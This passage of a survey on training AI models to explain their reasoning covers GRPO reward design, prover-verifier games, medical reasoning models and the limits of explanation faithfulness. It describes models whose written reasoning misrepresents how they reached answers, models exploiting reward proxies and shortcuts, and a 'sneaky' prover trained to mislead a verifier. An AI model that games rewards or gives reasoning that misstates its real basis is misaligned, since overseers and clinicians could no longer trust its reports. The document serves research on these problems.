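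Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a self-explaining network stable if, between neighboring inputs, its weights differ by at most a constant times the difference in the concepts. During training, however, they replace this limit with a penalty, so the trained network has no guaranteed bound.

A constraint on an average permits violations in individual cases, and there may be no model that satisfies a strict constraint and still predicts well. Someone also has to choose $\varepsilon$, which is fairly easy for the credit given to header words but hard for a written reason, because no particular value of the text loss separates good explanations from bad ones.

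## Reinforcement learning rewards for reasoning quality

Reason2Decide and CLSGen learn to explain by imitating reference rationales token by token. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody has to write the reasoning in advance, and the reward doesn't need a gradient, so it can depend on a yes-or-no check, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

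### How GRPO works

A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case. If answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a triage model writes 16 answers to the earache note, each with a reason followed by a recommendation, and 4 of them recommend the right level of care. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. If all 16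 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

To keep each update small, GRPO maximizes the group's average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good answer's probability beyond 20%. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves computation.

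### What a reward for the right answer leaves out

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer in separately marked parts. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance.

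Suppose two of the answers about the earache recommend the right level of care. One gives unrelieved pain as the reason, and the other gives a fever that the patient does not have. Both receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces citing the invented fever as strongly as citing the real pain. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers alone still often write invalid or inconsistent proofs.

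Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, and tested how well people could check its solutions. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

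### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large language model that writes solutions, and the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, estimates whether they are correct. In each round, the verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and then the prover is trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that do. Wrong solutions that convince the verifier are added to its training data for the next round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to mislead it.

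By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and more of the solutions were correct. But the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with a reward for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% with the correctness reward alone. Kirchner and colleagues tested only one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. Legibility also differs from faithfulness, since a reader can check a clear solution without knowing how the model really arrived at its answer.

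Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a separate model could turn illegible solutions into legible ones with less loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee tested this idea with smaller models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translations are post-hoc explanations, since training the translator leaves the solver unchanged.

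### Adding and multiplying rewards

In the theory behind the prover-verifier game, a correct solution from the helpful prover always earns more than a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. A weighted sum of rewards can break this rule. Take

$$R=\text{correctness}+w\times\text{coherence}$$

where correctness is 0 or 1 and coherence lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes four answers to one question:

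| Answer | Coherence | Sum, $w=0.5$ | Sum, $w=2$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, incoherent | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Correct, coherent | 0.9 | 1.45 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, coherent | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Wrong, incoherent | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

The coherent wrong answer gets a reward of $0.9w$ and the incoherent correct one gets $1+0.2w$. The wrong answer gets the higher reward if $0.7w>1$, or $w$ is above about 1.43. At $w=2$, the mean reward is 1.60. GRPO then gives the coherent wrong answer an advantage of 0.23 and the incoherent correct one −0.23, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answer.

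A small weight only partly solves the problem. If a group contains only the two wrong answers, their rewards are $0.9w$ and $0.2w$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever $w$ is. On questions that the model always gets wrong, it therefore learns to defend its wrong answers more coherently.

Multiplying correctness by coherence avoids both problems, because every wrong answer gets a reward of zero. But the incoherent correct answer gets only 0.20, which is below the group's mean of 0.275, so GRPO makes it less probable, as well as the wrong answers. A milder version is $\text{correctness}\times(1+w\times\text{coherence})$. With $w=2$, the two correct answers score 1.40 and 2.80, both above the mean of 1.05. Neither product rewards reasoning that is sound until the last step.

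Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade mathematical proofs by listing each proof's errors and then giving the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the model's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could receive full reward for a correct score even if it had invented the errors. They then trained a second model to rate the lists of errors, and multiplied the first model's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the ratings may overstate the improvement because they came from the same second model that was used in training.

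Shao and colleagues instead summed two rewards for the model that writes the proofs, weighting the proof's score by 0.76 and the quality of the model's review of its own proof by 0.24. A complete proof earns at least 0.76, one with minor errors between 0.38 and 0.62, and a fundamentally flawed one at most 0.24. These ranges don't overlap, so even an excellent review cannot give a worse proof a higher reward than a better one.

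However, putting correctness first does not always give the best training. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their game in which a solution received the verifier's score if its correctness matched the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This version worked worse than one that also penalized correct but unconvincing solutions. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different styles, which let the verifier tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without checking the mathematics.

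### Clinical-R1

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, adapted GRPO to medical exam questions. Their method, clinical-objective relative policy optimization (CRPO), is meant to reward accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness without human annotation:

$$r=10\,r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{reasoning}}+0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 if the model picks the right option. The reasoning reward is 1 if the answer follows the required layout of a diagnostic section, with an intuitive and an analytical part, and then a conclusion. It rises to 1.5 if the conclusion refers to the diagnostic section. The consistency reward is the share of "effective" tokens and is meant to discourage irrelevant text and switching languages. A wrong answer can earn at most 2 and a correct one at least 10, so CRPO is far from the threshold in the example.

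The reward therefore measures faithfulness and comprehensiveness only through the response's layout and a cross-reference, which adds 0.5 to a maximum reward of 12. A conclusion that refers to "the fever noted above" can earn this bonus even if the patient has no fever, or if the model recognized the right option immediately and didn't use the diagnostic section to reach it.

Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Some versions first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on about 5,000 of these questions. They then tested the model on other MedQA questions and on two sets it had not trained on. The table shows accuracy in percent.

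| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 46.8 | 10.5 |
| GRPO | 50.4 | 49.9 | 12.6 |
| CRPO | 52.4 | 55.1 | 14.9 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 51.1 | 48.9 | 12.6 |
| Distillation, then CRPO | 53.1 | 58.1 | 16.1 |

CRPO did better than GRPO on all three datasets, most clearly on MedMCQA. The reason is less clear, because the CRPO models also used a different answer layout. A model with the new layout but the old reward would have separated the two effects.

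LLM judges assessed the reasoning by counting particular features in each answer. Gu and colleagues define faithfulness as the number of distinct, correct and relevant medical claims, which does not measure whether those claims influenced the answer. After distillation, CRPO scored higher than GRPO on MedQA (12.95 against 11.09) but lower on MedXpertQA (10.66 against 12.07). CRPO's answers were also longer than GRPO's, and length alone tends to raise such counts.

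The judges found 0.76 unsupported claims per MedQA answer from the model trained with distillation and CRPO, 0.81 from the one trained with distillation and GRPO, and 0.69 from the untrained model. But the CRPO model made about twice as many correct claims as the untrained one, so unsupported claims made up a smaller share of its answers. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these counts may not match human judgment and that CRPO training can be unstable, particularly without distillation.

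### Logic trees for diagnosis

The cross-reference in Clinical-R1 does not test whether the conclusion follows from anything. Zang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *A Medical Multimodal Diagnostic Framework Integrating Vision-Language Models and Logic Tree Reasoning*, tried to test exactly that. Their model reads a patient's history together with images such as X-rays or CT scans. A parser then splits its reasoning into steps, each with two premises and a conclusion, and joins them into a tree. The objective is

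$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diag}}+\lambda_{\text{logic}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}+\lambda_{\text{align}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diag}}$ is the usual loss on the diagnosis. For the logic term, a rule-based program gives each step a score $f$ of 1 if its conclusion validly follows from the premises, 0.5 if the inference is weak, and 0 if the conclusion contradicts the premises or has no connection with them. Over $K$ steps,

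$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-f_k)$$

Four steps with scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 give a loss of 0.375. The training algorithm, DAPO, samples several lines of reasoning for each case and favors those that do well on diagnosis, logic and image use combined.

The logic score measures validity but not truth. "Severe ear pain always means a heart attack; this patient has severe ear pain; so this patient is having a heart attack" is valid and would score 1. The score also doesn't show whether the model relied on its stated steps to reach its diagnosis.

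The alignment term measures the agreement of text and image. The model condenses image $i$ into a list of numbers $v_i$ and the text of case $j$ into another list $t_j$, and $S$ is the similarity of two such lists. For a batch of $B$ cases,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(S(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low if each image resembles the text of its own case more than the texts of other cases. But $t_i$ represents the patient's history and the question, so this term does not compare the image with the reasoning that the model writes. It also averages over the whole text, and changing "left" to "right" may hardly affect it.

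Zang and colleagues tested the model on MedXpertQA and removed one component at a time:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 41.6 |
| Without the logic term | 72.3 | 35.7 |
| Without the alignment term | 70.7 | 39.1 |
| PPO instead of DAPO | 73.2 | 37.6 |
| Without images | 52.0 | 33.9 |

Removing the logic term lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, so rewarding valid steps seems to have helped the model diagnose. But when Zang and colleagues set the term's weight, $\lambda_{\text{logic}}$, too high, the model sacrificed accuracy to satisfy the rules, much like the model that favored a well-argued wrong answer.

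OpenAI's o1 scored 56.3% on the same benchmark and GPT-4V scored 42.8%. Both are general-purpose models, whereas Zang and colleagues trained theirs on MedXpertQA questions. Their model beat GPT-4V even without images, which suggests that much of the lead came from this training. On PubMedQA, which has no images, the model scored 78.8%, slightly below the 79.6% of Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google.

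The evidence for better explanations is weaker. Zang and colleagues graded the explanations by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares with a reference, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. The table shows how three other sentences would score, on a scale of 0 to 100, against the reference "There is consolidation in the left lower lobe".

| Sentence | ROUGE-L |
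|---|---|
| There is no consolidation in the left lower lobe | 94 |
| There is consolidation in the right lower lobe | 88 |
| The lower lobe of the left lung is consolidated | 35 |

The only correct sentence comes last. Zang and colleagues concede that ROUGE-L mainly measures shared wording, but they write that it correlates well with human judgments of medical reasoning. They support this by citing the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which tested arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Zang and colleagues could have used the logic program to score the finished explanations directly, but they report no such scores. Two domain experts found the explanations more coherent than those of other models, but no ratings are given.

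### X-ray reports that match their diagnoses

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis*, rewarded a model for consistency between its rationale and its predictions. Their "Reason-then-Summarize" model writes a report of findings from a chest X-ray, then fills in a list of 14 labels, most of them for diseases. The report and the labels can disagree. In one example, a version without reinforcement learning contradicted itself about a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

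To find such contradictions, a program called CheXbert converts the written report into the same 14 labels and compares them with the model's list. A condition earns 2 points if both call it present, 1 if both call it absent and 0.5 if it is uncertain. A mismatch costs 0.3. The consistency reward is the average over the 14 labels, and it forms part of a sum:

$$R=0.2\,R_{\text{consistency}}+0.5\,R_{\text{report}}+1.0\,R_{\text{labels}}+0.3\,R_{\text{wording}}+0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

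$R_{\text{report}}$ scores the report against the correct labels, and $R_{\text{labels}}$ scores the list against them using the same point system. $R_{\text{wording}}$ is the report's BERTScore similarity to a radiologist's report, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the right layout.

If the list contains two conditions and the report fully agrees with it, the consistency reward is $(2\times2+12\times1)/14=1.14$. If the report leaves out one of the two conditions, the consistency reward falls to 0.98, which lowers the total by only 0.03 after weighting. The point system also gives more points for agreement on a disease than for agreement on its absence. If the report and the list both add a disease that the patient does not have, the weighted consistency reward rises by 0.014, but the two accuracy rewards fall by a combined 0.14, so the total reward still falls.

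CheXbert's labels leave out most of a report's detail. For example, reports of fluid around the left lung and around the right lung receive the same label. CheXbert also supplied the correct labels for training and the labels for the final consistency test, so its errors affect those too. As in other systems that explain first but still see the input, the report may not have influenced the list.

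Zhao and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset with 222,758 training cases and 3,269 test cases. They first trained the model to imitate radiologists' reports and then applied GRPO with different combinations of rewards. Both columns show macro F1.

| Training | Agreement of report and list | Accuracy of list |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 89.06 | 35.71 |
| Labels and format | 89.45 | 34.09 |
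| Labels, format and consistency | 92.10 | 35.03 |
| All rewards except consistency | 75.68 | 27.42 |
| All rewards | 92.16 | 37.36 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding the consistency reward to GRPO with label and format rewards raised agreement by 2.65 points. This is probably a better estimate of the reward's benefit than the drop from 92.16 to 75.68 when it was removed, which they stress in concluding that it is essential. Imitation alone reached 89.06, and GRPO with only label and format rewards scored about the same. The low score of 75.68 seems to come from rewarding the report's accuracy and wording without also rewarding its consistency with the list.

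The full set of rewards improved the list's accuracy by 1.65 points over imitation. It also made the reports much shorter than radiologists' reports, a problem that Zhao and colleagues call length collapse. A shorter report contains fewer statements that could contradict the list, so some of the gain in agreement may come from omissions.

### Preferences between whole responses

Another way to avoid designing a reward is to train on pairs of responses, one of which is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

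$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big),\qquad r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes $y^+$ more probable relative to $y^-$.

The reward $r(y)$ is a sum over all the tokens in a response, and the loss does not specify which tokens made the response better. Suppose the preferred description of an X-ray has 40 tokens and is medically better only because it says "left" instead of "right". If training raises the log-probability of each of the other 39 tokens by 0.05, the sum grows by 1.95. Making "left" seven times as probable would increase the sum by the same amount.

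Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, found that medical models exploit differences in style. Expert preferences are expensive, so developers often use a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The references are usually shorter and more structured. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on such pairs, a model got better at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses and copied the length of the references, but its medical accuracy stopped improving. When asked whether the angles between the diaphragm and the ribs looked normal on an X-ray, one model answered correctly and gave an explanation before DPO, but incorrectly answered "No" afterwards.

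FIRE-MPO instead takes the model's own response and changes only the medically decisive words to make the other half of the pair. The loss then rewards only those words, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. For each pair, FIRE-MPO also adds noise over the relevant area in a copy of the image and reverses the preference for that copy, to discourage correct guesses without visual evidence.

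Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared FIRE-MPO with DPO and a third method, MMedPO, on the same set of correct radiology reports. For each report, they recorded which method most increased the probability of the medical words. This was FIRE-MPO for 59% of the reports and DPO for 14%, compared with the third expected for each method by chance. FIRE-MPO also had a higher average score than DPO across two sets of image questions and one set of X-ray reports, with 69.7 against 64.5 for one model and 67.4 against 62.7 for another.

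A separate test kept the loss fixed and varied only the style of the response pairs. On one set of image questions, accuracy was 56.6% when the two responses could differ in style, 62.1% when both had the short style of the references and 63.6% when both had the model's own style. On the other set, the corresponding figures were 57.4%, 61.2% and 58.1%. Matching the styles helped on both sets, but the best style differed between them. The noisy images contributed much less, raising the average score from 69.3 to 69.7. All of these tests were in radiology, and a language model judged the answers to the image questions.

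## What joint objectives can and cannot guarantee

A model trained with a joint objective gives a reason with every answer, and it is tempting to assume that the reason is the real one. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, introduced a dataset of more than 38,000 written explanations of X-ray findings and wrote that such explanations "enable the training of intrinsically explainable models". Bilal and colleagues likewise class chain-of-thought as intrinsic interpretability, in contrast to post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. The most natural argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

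1. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation.
2. Outputs that come from the same parameters rest on the same reasons.
3. Therefore, the explanation reports the reasons for the answer.

Reason2Decide and many similar systems use the same parameters to predict and explain, but shared parameters don't guarantee that both tasks use the same information. A language model can translate a recipe and add two numbers with the same parameters, but it doesn't use the recipe to do the sum. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large model could learn to predict labels and imitate human rationales equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. Even when both tasks use the same information, the explanation may not describe it. A triage model might rely on the pain score for both its recommendation and its explanation, yet write only about the ibuprofen.

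Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the second premise on T5 models trained to give an answer and a rationale together. In one test, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. Answers and rationales both withstood low noise and broke down at about the same noise level. In the other test, they hid the words that most influenced the answer and retrained the model. This harmed the rationales more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that most influenced the rationale also harmed the answers.

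These results suggest that T5's predictions and explanations are linked. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues describe such a link as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Two separate computations could pass the noise test, because enough noise in the question would degrade both outputs.

### The scanner mark

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the X-rays from the first two systems by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

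To test whether the network exploited this difference, Zech and colleagues varied it. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia in the training data, the AUROC was 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on their X-rays and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two systems. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia network could have used the token too, but Zech and colleagues did not show that it did.

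Now suppose a model with a joint objective does use it. In its training data, every patient with pneumonia has both consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air) and a metal mark on the X-ray. The other patients have neither. The table compares this model with one that examines the lungs.

| X-ray | Model that uses the lungs | Model that uses the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation and mark | "Consolidation", pneumonia | "Consolidation", pneumonia |
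| Neither | "Clear lungs", no pneumonia | "Clear lungs", no pneumonia |
| Consolidation only | "Consolidation", pneumonia | "Clear lungs", no pneumonia |
| Mark only | "Clear lungs", no pneumonia | "Consolidation", pneumonia |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of X-ray, on which the models behave identically. Suppose both give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and each token of the reference text 0.98. With $\alpha=0.7$ and the token losses averaged, both have a total loss of about 0.013. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't help, because a loss of this kind depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the reference answers and texts, while faithfulness depends on how the model arrives at them.

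Real reports also describe where the consolidation is, so the second model would have to examine the lungs to match them closely. It could examine the lungs to write the text and still take its answer from the mark. The text would then describe the patient accurately but give a false account of how the model reached its prediction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against confusing these two kinds of accuracy.

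The explanation term even discourages the faithful explanation, because radiologists don't write "there is a metal mark in the corner, so this is pneumonia". A model that gave this sentence a probability of 0.9 would have at most 0.1 left for the radiologist's sentence, so its summed loss on the radiologist's sentence would be at least 2.3.

Scoring the text by medical standards has the same effect. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) measures "expert alignment" by splitting an explanation into claims and grading them against criteria that specialists use. By such criteria, the sentence about consolidation would score well and the sentence about the mark would score badly. This example shows why *T-FIX* treats expert alignment as separate from faithfulness.

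Sun notes that joint training can still make answers and explanations more consistent with each other. But the model that uses the mark is already consistent, since its explanation supports its answer in all four rows of the table. The explanation is also plausible and coherent, and anyone could infer the answer from it.

Training on medical text doesn't reliably remove such shortcuts either. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study in which six models that learn to match images with text performed better on chest X-rays that showed a chest drain. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can detect the treatment instead of the disease.

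### What an attribution map might show

A post-hoc attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. For the model that uses the mark, the map might highlight the corner of the X-ray while the text describes the lungs. In this case, the post-hoc map would reveal more than the jointly trained explanation.

Even with post-hoc explanations, people may not notice that a model relies on an irrelevant signal. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on such signals, including a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. Attribution maps could confirm that a model relied on a visible tag if the researchers already suspected the tag and examined images that contained it. The maps worked less well when the signal was a blurred background, and they sometimes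 made it look as if a model relied on a signal when it did not.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that classified dog breeds. None of the three kinds of explanation tested helped people detect the irrelevant signal unless they had been told about it. Even then, the only kind that helped was the one that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance, and it helped only when the signal was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure detection and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some post-hoc methods when the signal is unknown.

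A map would be harder to read if the model recognized the hospital by something other than the metal token. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough for it to do so with at least 95% certainty. A map that highlighted most of the image would not tell a doctor much.

### Reasoning before the answer

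One remedy is to have the model write its reasoning first, so that the reasoning can affect the answer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that first learns to write step-by-step reasoning like a radiologist's. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the list of abnormalities it reports. However, a model's answer may already be determined before it starts to write. For example, a model that has detected the metal mark can describe consolidation and then give the same answer it would have given without that description.

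In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early decisions in five small language models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict the final answer from the state just before the reasoning began. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they pushed the internal state towards the opposite answer while the model was writing, the answer often changed, and the reasoning changed with it. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

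Models can change an early decision. When Cox and colleagues inserted misleading reasoning into questions about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The probes were also much weaker on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped most, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.88. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two much larger models trained to reason. On questions that mostly required recall, the answer was readable from the internal state long before it appeared in the text. On harder science questions, the text and the internal state developed more closely together.

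Reasoning first therefore offers more protection if the model needs the written steps to find the answer. It doesn't need them to detect a metal mark. Even sound reasoning may not influence the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of a model that wrote locally valid steps but did not use them, giving instead an answer it had reached earlier.

### Answering from the explanation alone

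A stricter remedy is to use a pipeline. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), one component selects a passage from a text, and a separately trained predictor receives only that passage. The passage is a faithful explanation in the sense that the predictor had no other information. This guarantee comes from the architecture rather than from a term in the loss.

But the guarantee covers only the second step. The scores used to select the passage need not be faithful to anything. In the X-ray example, the first model could detect the mark and write "consolidation", and the second could read "consolidation" and answer "pneumonia". The second model would have relied entirely on the text, but the first would have written that text because of the mark.

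If the two models train together, they can develop a private code. The first might write "opacity" when it detects the mark and "shadowing" when it doesn't, and the second would learn what each word stands for. *The Explanation Game* (2020) tries to prevent such trivial solutions when an explainer and a reader learn together. It bans common words, such as "the", from the explainer's messages and hides the classifier's prediction from the explainer part of the time. These rules make a code harder to learn, but the models could still build one from medical words.

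Researchers have also tried to adjust for explanations that give away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. It calculates the gain separately for explanations that reveal the answer on their own and for those that don't, then averages the two:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\bar g_{\text{leaking}}+\bar g_{\text{other}}\right)$$

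Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points, while the other 10 don't leak it and don't raise accuracy. The average gain is 45 points. The adjusted gain is only 25 because it weights the two groups equally, so ten cases carry half the weight. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage may keep the adjustment from working. Leaking the answer isn't a fault in itself, since a good explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis will usually make the diagnosis obvious.

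*WeNLEX* (2026) trains each explanation of an X-ray to reproduce the classifier's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A further training term converts the explanations into images and compares their features with those of the original X-rays. This is better than rewarding only resemblance to human text, because it ties the explanation more closely to the classifier. However, the explanation "consolidation" would reproduce a prediction of pneumonia equally well whether the classifier had used the lungs or a mark on the image.

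### Checking altered inputs

The last two rows of the table suggest a more direct test, which is to remove the consolidation or the mark and see whether the answer changes. A cruder version replaces the whole X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "Yes" to every question. Four others used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label. Replacing the X-ray changes every feature at once, so this version can't identify which feature a model used.

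In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) replaced only the lesion in each image with artificial tissue. Nine commercial models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, were correct on 83 to 89% of images with a lesion, but still reported the lesion on 41 to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. Some erasures were imperfect, and specialists still saw the lesion in 16 of the 36 they checked. On the other 20, the models reported it 43% of the time.

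Such tests can also be used in training. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on altered images, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But a model can learn to recognize the alterations themselves. An early version whose training edits were all erasures reported 43% of intact lesions as absent when an unfamiliar program had edited another part of the image. Adding harmless edits to its training lowered this to 16%.

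The improvement also did not carry over to unaltered images. Gurram and colleagues tested MedScope-4B on 103 pairs of colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, from the same patient. It scored 0.24, the same as before the training, on a scale from 0 (no ability to tell them apart) to 1 (perfect). Adding unaltered images to the training raised the score on similar pairs from a new hospital to 0.61, compared with 0.42 for MedScope-4B.

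These experiments tested answers rather than explanations, but tests of explanations have the same limitation, because they cover only the alterations someone thought to make. If a tester erased the metal mark and the diagnosis stayed the same, the model could still be recognizing the hospital from the rest of the image rather than using the lungs.

### Training on stand-ins for faithfulness

If tests can measure faithfulness, a researcher might add it to the loss directly, but nobody has fully faithful explanations to use as training targets. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses "pseudo-faithful" explanations. An attribution method estimates which word most influenced a prediction, and the model learns to name that word in its explanation. Any errors in the attribution method become part of the training targets.

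A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to imitate good reasoning without doing it. This is an example of a general risk in optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Joint training does not guarantee faithful explanations, but neither do post-hoc methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched the model's computation completely, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user may not know which ones.

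Even agreement on every prediction would not show that an explanation uses the same information as the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the simpler model could imitate the scores well while using different information, as the text about consolidation does in the X-ray example.

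Part of this argument is too strong. An explanation can be true and useful even if it leaves things out or doesn't cover every case. An attribution map that shows only the metal mark is a very incomplete account of a neural network, but it would be enough to keep a hospital from using that network.

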